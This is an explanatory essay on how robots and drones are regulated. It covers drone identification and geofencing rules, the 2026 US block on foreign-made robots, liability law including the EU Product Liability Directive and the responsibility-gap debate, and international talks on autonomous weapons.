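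Remote ID gives the police a chance to find a drone's pilot if they are listening for the signal, the drone is within range and nobody has disabled the transmitter, but it does not stop the drone from flying over an airport. In June 2024, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, reported that many local police forces knew little about Remote ID. The FAA was working on a tool to give them registration details but had no timetable for releasing it. China's proposed permanent identifiers for humanoid robots would need the same kind of support from police and other authorities to be of much use.

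A drone with geographic fencing compares its satellite position with a stored map and will not enter or take off in a prohibited area. DJI, the Chinese company that dominates the American drone market, built this feature into its drones for years, although US law did not require it. Pilots with permission to fly in a blocked area could apply to unlock it.

On 13 January 2025, DJI announced that it was removing the automatic blocks in the United States. Its app would instead show the FAA's zones with a warning that the pilot could dismiss. The timing drew criticism because a small drone had made a hole in the wing of a firefighting aircraft over Los Angeles four days earlier. DJI argued that the pilot should bear final responsibility, as in the FAA's approach, and that Remote ID now gave the authorities a way to enforce the rules.

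DJI's argument has some merit, because a manufacturer's map can be out of date and a block can delay a rescue team entitled to fly. But a dismissible warning does not stop a reckless pilot, and Remote ID helps only once the drone is in the air. Because the blocks were voluntary, DJI could remove them with an app update. Congress or the FAA could have prevented this by making them compulsory.

EU law requires some built-in limits on drones. A new drone in the lightest class, under 250 grams, must be unable to fly faster than 19 metres per second or climb more than 120 metres above its take-off point. Many heavier models must have "geo-awareness", which warns the pilot about restricted zones but does not have to block the flight.

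The built-in height limit also differs from the rule for pilots, who must keep the drone within 120 metres of the nearest point of the ground. The built-in limit is measured from the take-off point because a small drone can measure that height much more easily. A drone that takes off from a hilltop and flies out over a valley can therefore break the pilots' rule while staying within its built-in limit.

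### Delivery robots on pavements

Pavement robots are slow and light, so legislators can regulate them with simpler procedures. Since April 2023, Japan has let companies run remotely operated delivery robots on pavements after notifying the prefecture's public safety commission, without a full permit. The robots may not exceed 6 km/h, about a brisk walking pace. Each must fit within set dimensions, have an emergency stop and display its notification number so that a pedestrian with a complaint can identify the operator.

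Rules for delivery robots can easily miss new designs. Interconnects' *The Collingridge Dilemma and Current Policy on Robots* describes American state laws that covered wheeled delivery robots but not Spot, a four-legged robot made by Boston Dynamics. The UN regulation covers cars, buses, lorries and certain light vehicles. GlobalAutoRegs' *Regulatory fitness for Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reports that UN expert groups think delivery robots may need their own vehicle category.

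### The US block on foreign-made robots

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates radio equipment in the United States, restricted a much wider group of robots on 28 July 2026. It added foreign-produced "advanced robotic devices" to its Covered List of equipment that poses an unacceptable national security risk. Most electronic devices need FCC authorisation before anyone can import, market or sell them there, and equipment on the list cannot receive it. The FCC can therefore block a robot before it reaches a customer, without monitoring how anyone uses it.

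According to the FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Announces Addition of Foreign-Produced Power Inverters* (2026), a group of executive agencies had determined that foreign governments could use such robots to spy on Americans or take control of them remotely, and that relying on foreign supplies was itself a danger. After that determination, the law required the FCC to list the robots.

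The category covers mobile robots on land, including humanoids and four-legged machines, but not arms bolted to a factory floor. Le Fil Robotique's *Les restrictions de la FCC sur les robots pourraient accélérer le passage* (2026) lists further criteria: a weight above 4.4 pounds (2 kg), cameras or other sensors, navigation software, and a data connection of at least 200 kilobits per second.

Despite the references to navigation, the block depends on where a robot is made, regardless of the company's nationality or how autonomously or safely the robot behaves. An American company needs an exemption for a humanoid it makes abroad, even if an identical machine needs none because it qualifies as American-made. Le Fil Robotique reports that 65% of the cost of a robot's components must be domestic for it to qualify, rising to 75% in 2029. The Department of War can exempt a foreign-made model after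 a review, which reportedly takes four to eight weeks.

The block applies only to new models. According to an FCC fact sheet (2026), shops can still import and sell already authorised models, owners can keep using their robots, and the measure does not affect purchases by the federal government. Unitree, the Chinese maker of the G1 humanoid, told investors that its future models might be shut out of the American market but its main current products remained authorised (Ma, 2026, *China’s Unitree Robotics flags risks to future US sales under FCC restrictions*).

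This makes the measure slow to reduce the risk that prompted it. If a foreign government can take over a robot through its data connection, it can also take over those already in American warehouses. Refusing updates to those robots would increase the risk, so the FCC issued a limited waiver for certain changes to authorised models, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). Paganini (2026), in *FCC Restricts New Foreign Robots and Inverters Over Security Risks*, reports that the waiver allows security updates until 2029.

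The FCC had taken the same approach to foreign-made drones in December 2025. The robot measure's effect on companies depends largely on where they manufacture. MassRobotics, a robotics organisation in Boston, surveyed 14 companies about it in August 2026. Le Fil Robotique reports that 43% expected it to help them, 43% expected it to hurt them, and companies that already manufactured in the United States saw an advantage.

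## Liability, insurance and legal status

If a robot with a permit to use the pavement injures somebody, liability law determines who pays. Liability rules restrict robots indirectly. They do not forbid any design, but a company that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to prevent them. Philosophers have argued for two decades about whether anyone is responsible for harmful behaviour that a robot learned by itself.

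### The responsibility gap

In 2004, Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, argued that often nobody is. The argument has four premises:

1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they know the relevant facts and can choose to act differently.
2. With a machine, this kind of control depends on prediction. A manual tells operators what the machine will do, and by using it as described they accept responsibility. Someone who burns down a house with a candle is to blame, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is, because no user expects that of a candle.
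3. Nobody can predict what a learning machine will do. A neural network contains no list of what it has learned, so engineers can only test it from outside. If it keeps learning in use, it has to make mistakes in order to improve.
4. Society cannot do without such machines, because simpler ones cannot handle tasks like controlling traffic or exploring planets.

If the first three premises are true, society must either give up learning machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of what they do. The fourth premise rules out giving them up. Matthias imagines an advanced version of AIBO, Sony's robot dog, that learns to gallop because it saves battery power, and then runs into a small child. Sony did not program the gallop, and the parents only switched the robot on.

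The third premise is too broad, because a manufacturer can freeze the model before sale or set limits that learning cannot alter. If a separate controller caps the robot dog's speed, the dog can try out different gaits without hitting anyone hard.

Matthias also demands very precise prediction. Sony could not know that a particular dog would hit a particular child, but it could expect some of many thousands of running dogs to hit children. Matthias replies in a footnote that a statistic does not guarantee against errors and so does not settle who is responsible. That is a reasonable point about blame, but a court does not need such a guarantee if it only has to decide who pays for the child's treatment.

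Strict liability is a duty to pay for harm without proof of fault, so the court does not need a prediction here either. In Britain, for example, the keeper of a tiger is liable if it mauls someone, however carefully he locked the cage. Matthias even mentions insurance and taxes as ways to share the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault. The argument may show that nobody can be blamed for some accidents, but it does not show that the victims must go uncompensated.

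### Four gaps, or too many responsible people

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, call the gap in blame the "culpability gap" and add three others. The second gap, in moral accountability, arises when people cannot explain their own actions because they relied on a system they don't understand, as when a doctor cannot give reasons for a diagnosis. The third, in public accountability, arises when citizens cannot get an explanation from a government that uses privately built software. The fourth, in active responsibility, arises when engineers and managers do not recognise their duty to prevent harm, or lack the ability or motivation to fulfil it.

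They also point out that culpability gaps existed before learning machines. In a large bureaucracy, so many people contribute to a decision that each of them may have a good excuse. A driverless car also involves many parties, including the manufacturer, its software suppliers, the agency that sets standards and the other drivers whose data trained the system.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn against "legal solutionism", the belief that a new liability rule can close responsibility gaps. A robot maker could treat compensation as a running cost and never tell a bereaved family why the robot acted as it did. Liability is therefore not enough, but that is no reason to do without it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci themselves worry about culpability gaps partly because they make victims less likely to receive compensation.

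Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, denies that there is a responsibility gap. A lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own would be callous to dismiss this as bad luck. He owes the parents an account of what happened and an assurance that he took care. Kiener concludes that people are answerable for a harm if they caused it and had a duty to guard against it, even if they did nothing wrong. When software drives the lorry, the engineers, testers, compliance officers and users may all meet both conditions, so the difficulty is that too many people are responsible.

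People who are answerable for an accident owe an explanation rather than compensation. A driver who shows the parents that he took every precaution has given them that explanation, but under strict liability he would still have to pay. Kiener's view also requires each of these people to have "caused" the accident, which is easier to accept for a driver than for someone who tested one sensor two years earlier.

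When several parties are responsible for an injury, courts can already apply joint and several liability, which lets the injured person claim the full sum from any one of them. That party then has to recover the others' shares.

### How liability changes a design

Suppose a robot has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing €200,000 of harm during its working life, which makes the expected harm €200 per robot. An €80 sensor would halve the chance of an accident and so prevent €100 of expected harm. If the manufacturer has to pay for every accident, the sensor saves it more than it costs, so the manufacturer will fit it even if no regulation requires it.

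If only 60% of victims recover their losses, perhaps because the others cannot prove what went wrong, the sensor saves the manufacturer only €60 per robot. That is less than its €80 cost, so the manufacturer leaves it out. Over 10,000 robots, the manufacturer saves €800,000 on sensors and pays €600,000 more in compensation, and there are five more accidents. The sensor pays for itself only if at least 80% of victims recover their losses.

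Rules about evidence therefore matter as much as rules about who is liable. A court could also make up for the missing claims by raising awards. If 60% of victims recover damages, raising awards from €200,000 to about €333,000 would restore the full incentive. Punitive damages in the United States can have this effect, although juries do not calculate them this way.

Bankruptcy weakens the incentive too. A start-up with €50,000 in assets cannot pay more than that for an accident, so the sensor saves it at most €25. Compulsory insurance would guarantee that the victim gets paid, but the incentive to fit the sensor would then depend on how the insurer sets the premium. If the premium is the same with or without the sensor, the manufacturer saves nothing by fitting it. To make the sensor worth fitting, the insurer would have to inspect the design and charge at least €80 less for the safer robot.

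### Fault, product liability and strict liability

Most legal systems combine three basic rules:

| Rule | Who pays | What the injured person must prove | Main weakness for robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault | Anyone whose carelessness caused the harm | Carelessness, harm and the link between them | Nobody pays if everyone was careful |
| Product liability | The manufacturer | A defect, harm and the link between them | A defect in a trained model is hard to prove |
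| Strict operator liability | Whoever keeps or runs the robot | That the robot caused the harm | The operator cannot redesign the robot |

Germany applies strict operator liability to cars and requires them to be insured. A car's keeper must pay for injuries even when not at fault, up to €5 million per accident, or €10 million if the car's automated driving function caused the accident.

Under a British Act of 2018, if an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer must compensate the injured person and can then claim against the manufacturer or anyone else at fault. The injured person doesn't have to find out whether a sensor or a software update failed. The insurer's duty is separate from the duties of the company responsible for the car's authorisation.

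Guerra, Parisi and Pi (2021), in *Liability for robots II*, propose a combination that they call manufacturer residual liability. A careless operator pays for the accident, and a careless victim bears the loss. If both were careful, the manufacturer pays, whether or not the robot had a defect. Their model of the expected cost of accidents is

*(wz / r) · p(x, y) · L*

Here *w* and *z* measure how much the operator and the victim do the things that bring them into contact, and *x* and *y* measure how careful each is. The factor *p* falls as they take more care, *L* is the loss from an accident, and *r* is the manufacturer's spending on safer design. The whole expression is divided by *r* because that spending reduces the risk every time anyone uses the robot.

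The operator and the victim both take care, because neither pays for an accident if they were careful. The manufacturer then expects to pay for every remaining accident, so it chooses its safety spending *r* to minimise *r + wzpL/r*. The solution, *r = √(wzpL)*, also minimises the cost to society. If robots and people come into contact four times as often, the manufacturer should spend twice as much on safety.

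A careful operator, however, has no direct reason to use the robot less. Guerra and colleagues expect manufacturers to pass their accident costs on to operators through the price. This should work for a robot rented by the hour, but an operator who has already bought one pays nothing extra for using it more. The proposal also assumes that a human operator has some control over the robot, so it does not cover fully autonomous robots.

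Guerra and colleagues compare their rule with two others. The legal scholar Eric Talley argues that negligence rules, with some reforms, can give the right incentives for self-driving cars. The economist Steven Shavell would impose strict liability for automated vehicles but have the damages paid to the state. Guerra and colleagues object that victims would then receive nothing and have little reason to sue. In the sensor example, Shavell's rule could reduce the share of accidents the manufacturer pays for to well below 60%.

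### The revised Product Liability Directive

The European Union has kept strict liability for defective products and made defects easier to prove. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. The original wording was "after 9 December", which left products first sold on that day under neither the old law nor the new one. A correction in May 2026 fixed this.

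Member states must turn the Directive into national law by the same date. Germany's parliament passed its version in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reports that Austria's government had not sent a bill to parliament five days before the deadline. People generally cannot sue a private company under a directive alone, so Austrian victims may have to rely on the older law for a while.

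The Directive counts software, including AI models that run in the cloud, as a product. If a manufacturer builds another company's defective vision model into a robot, an injured person can claim the whole loss from either company. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the importer is liable too. A company that substantially modifies a robot without the manufacturer's involvement, and then sells it or puts it into service, counts as its manufacturer. This could include a dealer who retrains second-hand humanoids for a new job.

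Courts must also consider how a product's ability to learn after sale affects its safety. According to the Directive's recitals, people can legitimately expect designers to prevent hazardous behaviour, so a manufacturer that gives a product the ability to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm it causes. On this reasoning, Sony would be liable for harm caused by the galloping dog.

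Manufacturers can normally avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the sale. They cannot do so if the defect comes from software within their control, or from their failure to supply an update needed for safety. A manufacturer keeps control for as long as it can send updates.

A manufacturer still has a defence if the most advanced knowledge available could not have revealed the defect. Sony might argue that nobody could have discovered the gallop in advance. A court could answer that the defect was the dog's ability to learn new gaits without a speed limit, which any engineer could have noticed. Member states may remove this defence for particular kinds of product, so a manufacturer could be liable for an accident in one country but not for the same accident in another.

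The injured person still has to prove the defect, the harm and the link between them, but the Directive makes this easier in several ways:

- Once a claim is plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. This could include the safety records that machinery law makes available only to the authorities.
- The court presumes a defect if the manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence, if the robot obviously malfunctioned, or if it broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm. A robot without a legally required log breaks such a rule.
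- If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the injured person only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. They do not have to explain how the AI works.

The manufacturer can try to rebut any of these presumptions. In the example, the manufacturer will fit the sensor if the rules allow more than 80% of victims to recover damages, up from 60%. Nobody can yet measure how much the rules would change that share.

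The Directive covers death, injury, recognised psychological harm, damage to property not used exclusively for work, and the loss of private data. It does not cover purely financial losses, invasions of privacy or discrimination. Matthias also imagined a learning lift that strands an executive on the 34th floor and makes him miss an important meeting. The executive would get no compensation under the Directive. For the losses it covers, neither a contract nor national law can cap the manufacturer's liability. The right to compensation normally expires ten years after the product reached the market.

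The Directive does not require manufacturers to buy insurance, so victims may still be unable to collect compensation from a bankrupt start-up. Member states may set up compensation schemes for such cases. The Commission must report by December 2030 on the availability of product liability insurance.

### The withdrawn AI liability directive

Product liability does not apply if the robot had no defect but its operator was careless, for example because a warehouse never cleaned the robot's laser scanner. The injured person then has to prove fault under national law. In 2022, the Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive for such claims. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that the defendant's fault had caused what the system did.

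The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of an effort to simplify EU law. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, describes a debate in the European Parliament in October 2026 at which Socialists and Greens called for new liability rules. The Green member Kim van Sparrentak wants the rules to cover AI testing and development as well. Arba Kokalari of the centre-right replied that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook.

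Kokalari's reply does not address compensation, because fines under the AI Act go to the authorities, not the injured person. The reply is even weaker for robots, because the July 2026 changes removed machinery from most of the Act.

### Recent court cases

In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami held Tesla 33% responsible for a 2019 crash in which one of its cars ran through a junction and hit a parked car, killing a young woman and seriously injuring her boyfriend. Tesla's driver-assistance system, Autopilot, was on, and the driver had bent down to look for his phone. The jury set the total compensation at $129 million. Tesla's share of that, plus $200 million in punitive damages, came to about $243 million. Tesla said it would appeal.

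The claimants argued that Tesla should have stopped drivers from using Autopilot on roads for which it was not designed. The verdict therefore awarded damages for the lack of a technical restriction that no law required. Evidence was a problem here too, because Tesla had said that it did not have certain data from the crash until an expert for the claimants recovered the data from the car's computer. Tesla denied hiding them.

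People who supervise such systems can also face penalties. In 2019, a Tesla on Autopilot ran a red light in California and killed two people. The driver received probation and had to pay $23,000 in restitution.

Many claims never reach a verdict. The woman whom a Cruise car dragged along a San Francisco street in 2023 reportedly settled for between $8 million and $12 million, roughly four to six times the total of the three fines Cruise paid over the crash.

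None of these cases shows a responsibility gap, because the claimants or prosecutors could identify a choice by a person or company. But the Tesla cases involved a human who was supposed to be watching the road, and courts have had much less experience with robots that nobody supervises.

### Electronic persons

In February 2017, the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider several ways of dealing with harm caused by robots, including compulsory insurance like that for cars, a compensation fund for damage that insurance does not cover, and a register linking each robot to its fund. Manufacturers and owners who paid into a fund might get limited liability. In the long run, the most sophisticated robots might become "electronic persons", responsible for making good any damage they cause.

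An injured person would benefit from having only one defendant. They could claim against the robot's fund without working out whether the manufacturer, the owner or a software supplier was at fault. But somebody has to put money into the fund. If it holds €50,000 and nobody else is liable, the €80 sensor saves only €25, as with the start-up. The robot has no wealth of its own to protect, and the manufacturer would leave the sensor out.

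In April 2018, more than 150 experts in robotics, law, medicine and ethics objected to legal personhood for robots in an open letter to the European Commission. They thought that the European Parliament had overestimated what robots could do and that science fiction had distorted its view of them. They rejected giving robots the status of a natural person because robots would then acquire human rights, such as dignity and citizenship. They also rejected the company and the trust as models, because a company has people who represent and direct it, and a trust, in which one party manages property for another, also ultimately needs a human being.

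The objection about human rights is weak, because the Parliament had proposed a duty to pay, and companies have such duties without being citizens. The comparison with companies raises a more serious difficulty. An electronic person, like a company, would have people behind it who built it and profit from it, and the new status could shield them from claims. Bryson had the same concern about companies that present a robot as the responsible party.

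The Parliament itself dropped the idea in October 2020, when it declared that AI systems did not need legal personality. It instead proposed strict liability for the operators of high-risk AI, with compulsory insurance and a ceiling of €2 million for death or injury. The Commission did not adopt that plan either, and the revised Product Liability Directive places liability mainly on manufacturers.

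Some American states have since ruled out legal personhood for AI. Idaho did so in 2022 and North Dakota in 2023, and in 2024 Utah barred its public bodies from granting or recognising it. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would bar AI from owning property, which would prevent a robot from having its own compensation fund. These states could still require owners to register and insure their robots, which would give injured people most of what the Parliament had hoped to achieve with electronic persons.

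## Prohibitions on autonomous weapons

Liability law gives robot makers a reason to prevent accidents, but weapons are designed to harm people, and someone injured in an air strike can rarely sue the army that ordered it. Scientists and campaigners have therefore asked governments to prohibit some armed robots outright. They are concerned about autonomous weapon systems, which select and attack targets without further human action once activated. A drone whose pilot picks every target by remote control is not one, even if software does most of the flying.

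Since about 1980, navies have used a simple kind of autonomous weapon, ship-mounted guns that can detect and shoot down incoming missiles by themselves. Drones that hunt for targets on land are newer. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), a campaign paper, gives Ukraine as an example of where they have been deployed. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the drones have appeared in a few conflicts, according to activists, but have not been rolled out widely.

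### A ban for some weapons, limits for the rest

Most supporters of a treaty would not ban autonomous guns on ships. *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a paper by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), sets out the rule they favour. States would prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people directly, and restrict all others by type of target, area, duration, situation and scale of use. Since 2021 the ICRC has also asked that a person supervise the restricted weapons and be able to switch them off in time.

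Under this rule, a navy could still defend a ship against missiles, and an air force could send a drone to look for enemy radars in a defined area for half an hour. Neither could release a drone over a town to look for men with rifles, even if it usually found the right men.

Area and time are limited because a commander can judge only what he knows about. A drone confined to a radius of 1 km searches about 3 square kilometres, and a commander who has just studied aerial images may know what will be there for the next ten minutes. With a radius of 5 km, the area grows to 79 square kilometres, and nobody can predict which buses will drive through it in the next six hours.

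Weapons law already mandates a technical restriction of this kind. Since 1996, the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which restricts arms such as mines and incendiary bombs, has limited how long anti-personnel mines scattered from aircraft or artillery can remain active. At most one in ten may fail to destroy itself within 30 days, and at most one in a thousand may still work after 120 days. A time limit for drones could take the same form.

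Proposed rules on autonomous weapons usually aim to preserve "meaningful human control", which is hard to quantify. According to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), a summary of the Guardian's coverage, the US military reportedly aims for 1,000 AI-assisted targeting decisions an hour. One officer approving all of them would have 3.6 seconds for each, while a hundred officers sharing the work would have six minutes for each. Neither arrangement involves an autonomous weapon by the usual definition, because a human approves every decision, but an officer with 3.6 seconds per decision has very little control.

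Governments also disagree about whether to keep the word "lethal" in the definition of autonomous weapons. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, the United States, Russia, China, India, Israel and Ukraine are among those that want to keep it. Brazil, Ireland, Mexico and others object that the laws of war do not classify weapons by whether they kill, and that an autonomous weapon can also destroy objects.

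### What scientists asked for

In September 2009 the roboticist Noel Sharkey, the physicist Jürgen Altmann and the philosophers Peter Asaro and Robert Sparrow founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control in Sheffield. They wanted states to discuss banning the development, deployment and use of armed autonomous systems. Unlike the current diplomatic debate, their proposals also covered limits on the range and weapons of remotely controlled machines and a ban on putting nuclear weapons on uncrewed machines. In 2013 more than 270 computer scientists, engineers and other experts signed the committee's call for a ban on weapons that decide to use force without human control.

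In July 2015, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter at an AI conference in Buenos Aires. Thousands of AI and robotics researchers signed it, asking for a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control", which excluded defensive systems. Their main concern was an arms race. They argued that autonomous weapons, unlike nuclear weapons, would need no rare materials, so once the major powers had developed them, they would become cheap and reach terrorists and warlords.

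In August 2017, 116 founders and heads of robotics and AI companies wrote to the members of the CCW. They warned of a third revolution in warfare and implored the members to "find a way to protect us all from these dangers". News reports described the letter as another call for a ban, though its wording was vaguer. The signatories also complained that the UN had cancelled the first meeting of its new expert group because some states had not paid their contributions.

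In 2018, thousands of individuals and more than a hundred organisations pledged not to take part in making or trading lethal autonomous weapons. The same year, more than 50 AI researchers announced a boycott of KAIST, a South Korean university that had opened a laboratory with an arms company. They dropped it within days, when the university's president promised not to develop autonomous weapons that lacked meaningful human control. A boycott can work quickly on a university that needs foreign collaborators, but it would have little effect on an arms manufacturer.

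Not all roboticists supported a ban. Arkin, who designed the ethical governor for armed robots, preferred a moratorium because he thought these robots might one day treat civilians better than soldiers do.

### Would machines kill fewer civilians?

Supporters of a ban argue that machines cannot reliably tell civilians from fighters. Software can recognise a rifle, but a farmer may carry one, and the law also protects soldiers who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight. The software would also have to judge what people are doing and why.

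Arkin replies by comparing robots with human soldiers. In a 2006 US Army survey of troops in Iraq, about one in ten said they had mistreated civilians, and fewer than half agreed that civilians deserved dignity and respect. Arkin argues that a robot feels no fear or desire for revenge, and that it can hold fire when a frightened soldier would shoot, because nobody dies if the robot is hit. Russia made a related claim at a preparatory meeting in September 2026. Its delegate said that autonomous weapons could significantly reduce the harmful effects of using force, according to an automatic transcript of the meeting, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

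The ICRC answers that makers of new weapons often promise greater precision, but the most technologically sophisticated recent wars have brought widespread devastation. This is good evidence that precision alone does not protect civilians. It is weaker evidence on whether a particular machine would make fewer mistakes than a particular soldier, since commanders' choice of targets may have caused much of the devastation. No public trial has compared the two in realistic conditions. Until one does, the argument about accuracy favours caution, though better machines could change that.

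The argument from dignity holds that it is wrong for a machine to decide that a person should die, because it cannot understand what a life is worth. Critics reply that an artillery shell cannot understand this either. But somebody decided to fire the shell at a particular place, whereas nobody has made such a decision about the person killed by a drone that searches a town for hours. Anyone who accepts this argument has a reason to ban weapons that target people even if they become more accurate than soldiers, while someone who cares only about the number of deaths does not.

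### Blame, escalation and rivals

War also widens the responsibility gap. War crimes generally require intent or something close to it, so a commander who reasonably trusted a weapon that then killed a family would probably not be guilty of one. Opponents of new rules reply that the commander is still accountable for the decision to launch, and that a state must make reparation for its forces' violations. Both points are correct in law, but states at war seldom admit violations or compensate victims.

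Another worry is that autonomous weapons could escalate conflicts. Two opposing swarms could react to each other faster than any officer could intervene, and a government that risks no soldiers may be more willing to start a fight. Remotely controlled drones already have the second effect, so a ban on autonomy would not remove it. Some defenses also need an autonomous weapon's speed, such as when a crew has seconds to stop a missile. The two-part rule accommodates these cases by allowing defensive systems aimed at objects.

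The laws of war already apply to weapons that use AI, and for this reason Russia's delegate saw no convincing argument for additional prohibitions. Armies may not use indiscriminate weapons, and a 1977 treaty obliges its members to check whether each new weapon would break international law. But each government conducts that check itself, usually in secret, and few are known to do so systematically. The ICRC holds that existing law restricts autonomous weapons but leaves some questions unresolved. For example, the law does not settle how long a drone may search before the decision to launch it no longer counts as a decision about the target.

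The remaining objection is that rivals will not comply. The ICRC points to a CCW protocol that prohibited blinding lasers before armies had begun to use them widely. But armies had little need for those lasers, whereas a drone that can finish its attack after jamming cuts its radio link is extremely useful. The 1997 landmine treaty is a closer comparison. It made the mines much rarer even though the United States, Russia and China never joined. In 2025, however, Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave it because of the threat from Russia. A treaty without the main military powers can therefore change how other countries act, but perhaps only while those countries feel safe.

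### The conference in Geneva

The CCW has 128 member states and decides by consensus, so any one can block a decision. In early September 2026, after three years of work, its expert group adopted a report on what an agreement could contain. Human Rights Watch (2026) welcomed the report's description of lethal autonomous weapons and its statement that human control and judgment are necessary. But Russia, the United States and others had insisted on cuts. The final text no longer mentions design and development, so an agreement based on it might let a state build a weapon it could not lawfully use. The text also refers only to the laws of war, so such an agreement would probably not cover police robots.

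On 22 October, before the review conference opened on 16 November, a coalition of 50 states proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026). Brazil, Mexico, Panama, New Zealand, Ireland, Austria and Belgium pressed for a binding treaty within a year. The Guardian counted more than 100 states that wanted new law. The legal news site Jurist cites a campaign tally of 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to one.

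Russia objected to the agenda on the first day and kept out observers, including the European Union. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, reports that delegates continued informally to get around Russia's veto. According to Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, supporters began with a mandate to negotiate a binding protocol, then settled for an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions. By about 2 a.m. on Saturday, during the last night, they had retreated to a text that left its legal force open but still promised to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly rejected both phrases. By 3:30, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the text no longer included prohibitions and restrictions.

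The conference adopted that version on 21 November. The expert group will draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028 and recommend whether it should be binding. The group works by consensus, so any member can still block an agreement.

The main governments took the following positions:

- **Russia** wants talks to stay within the CCW, opposes new prohibitions, and would let each state decide how humans control its weapons.
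- **The United States** proposed five more years of talks on voluntary guidelines. In September it had asked for a mandate of several years to clarify how existing law applies, and for states to exchange information on their own practice.
- **China** was willing to accept a new protocol. This may cost it little, because it has defined the weapons narrowly. In a 2018 paper, it listed features such as the impossibility of stopping the weapon once it has started and an ability to learn beyond human expectations. Few generals would order a weapon like that.
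- **France and Germany** had joined the October call for a negotiating mandate, but in Geneva France proposed a "hybrid document" with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany an "international instrument" instead of a binding protocol.

Observers disagree about how to divide the blame. Diplomats told the Guardian that Russia was filibustering while the Americans looked for a consensus text. Løvold, who works for a group that campaigns for a treaty, says both governments got the veto they wanted. The American request for five years suggests no urgency, but it was Russia that refused the final compromise on the word "negotiate".

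Løvold concludes that states serious about a treaty will have to seek it outside the CCW. Human Rights Watch (2022) had already recommended a separate process with majority voting and a clear deadline, which is how states agreed the bans on landmines and cluster munitions. The UN General Assembly could also start such a process, since it too votes by majority. In November 2025, 156 states backed a resolution on autonomous weapons in one of its committees, but Stop Killer Robots regretted that the resolution only encouraged further exchanges. South Africa, which supports negotiations, warned in September that moving them out of the CCW could deepen divisions.

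### Two identical drones

Two drones with the same camera, processor and explosive charge may differ in legal status because of their software. One attacks only the vehicle that its pilot has marked, using its camera to follow the vehicle if jamming cuts the radio link, so it falls outside the definition of an autonomous weapon. The other chooses which vehicle to attack, and might be illegal over a town. Their software differs by only a few lines, which the owner could change after an inspection.

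Inspectors can verify limits on missiles or tanks by counting them, because these weapons are hard to hide and slow to build. Inspecting software would require armies to show rivals their most sensitive code, and trained networks are difficult to interpret even with full access. Englert and colleagues' proof about the railway switch also rules out a test that works for every program.

In 2013 Altmann and the physicist Mark Gubrud proposed checking individual attacks instead of machines. For each attack, the army would store the sensor images and the operator's commands in a file and immediately send an international agency the file's cryptographic hash, a short code computed from its contents. The agency could not reconstruct the file from the hash, so the army's tactics would stay secret. If investigators later requested the file, they could detect any alteration because its hash would no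 longer match the one the agency had received.

Random checks could then be efficient. If one attack in 100 lacked an operator's command, inspectors who examined 300 records at random would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one. But the records must be complete and accurate. An army could leave out the illegal attacks, or have software enter the operator's approval automatically, and the hash would show only that the false entry had not been changed since. Personal keys for operators would make false approvals harder to enter, but an officer could still let a machine use a key.

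The restrictions on use are easier to observe. Wreckage and video can show where a drone struck, what it hit and perhaps how long it had been flying. If a weapon declared for use against radars destroys a market 40 km from the agreed area, investigators have strong evidence of a violation without seeing any code. But they would need the drone's memory or a witness to tell whether an attack on a person was autonomous or remotely controlled.

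These remedies therefore work much better for a state that wants to prove its good conduct, or for an inquiry into a particular attack, than for finding a determined cheat. The members made even that harder by removing references to traceability and predictability from the September report. France noted at the preparatory meeting that experts still had to discuss legal reviews of modified systems and limits on a system's ability to change its own mission settings. Both matter more for a weapon that learns, because its behaviour can change without anyone installing an update.

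A treaty can be useful even when verification is poor. The 1972 convention on biological weapons has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union secretly broke it on a huge scale. Most members still appear to have complied, and the ban gives officials, companies and scientists grounds to refuse to work on biological weapons.

### National policies and companies' refusals

The United States has had a directive on autonomous weapons since 2012. As revised in 2023, it requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must review many autonomous weapons before development and again before deployment, although the deputy secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. The directive does not forbid any category of autonomous weapon, and the department that wrote it can change it. Stanciuc notes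 that the Pentagon set up an Autonomous Warfare Command in October 2026.

Some companies have set stricter limits. In October 2022 Boston Dynamics, Unitree and four other firms promised not to arm their general-purpose robots or help others to do so, and to check customers' plans where possible. A manufacturer has much less control over what buyers attach to its robots than over what it sells. In 2023, for example, US Marines fired a rocket launcher from a Unitree robot dog. Ghost Robotics, a competitor that did not sign, had already let a partner show one of its robot dogs with a rifle on its back.

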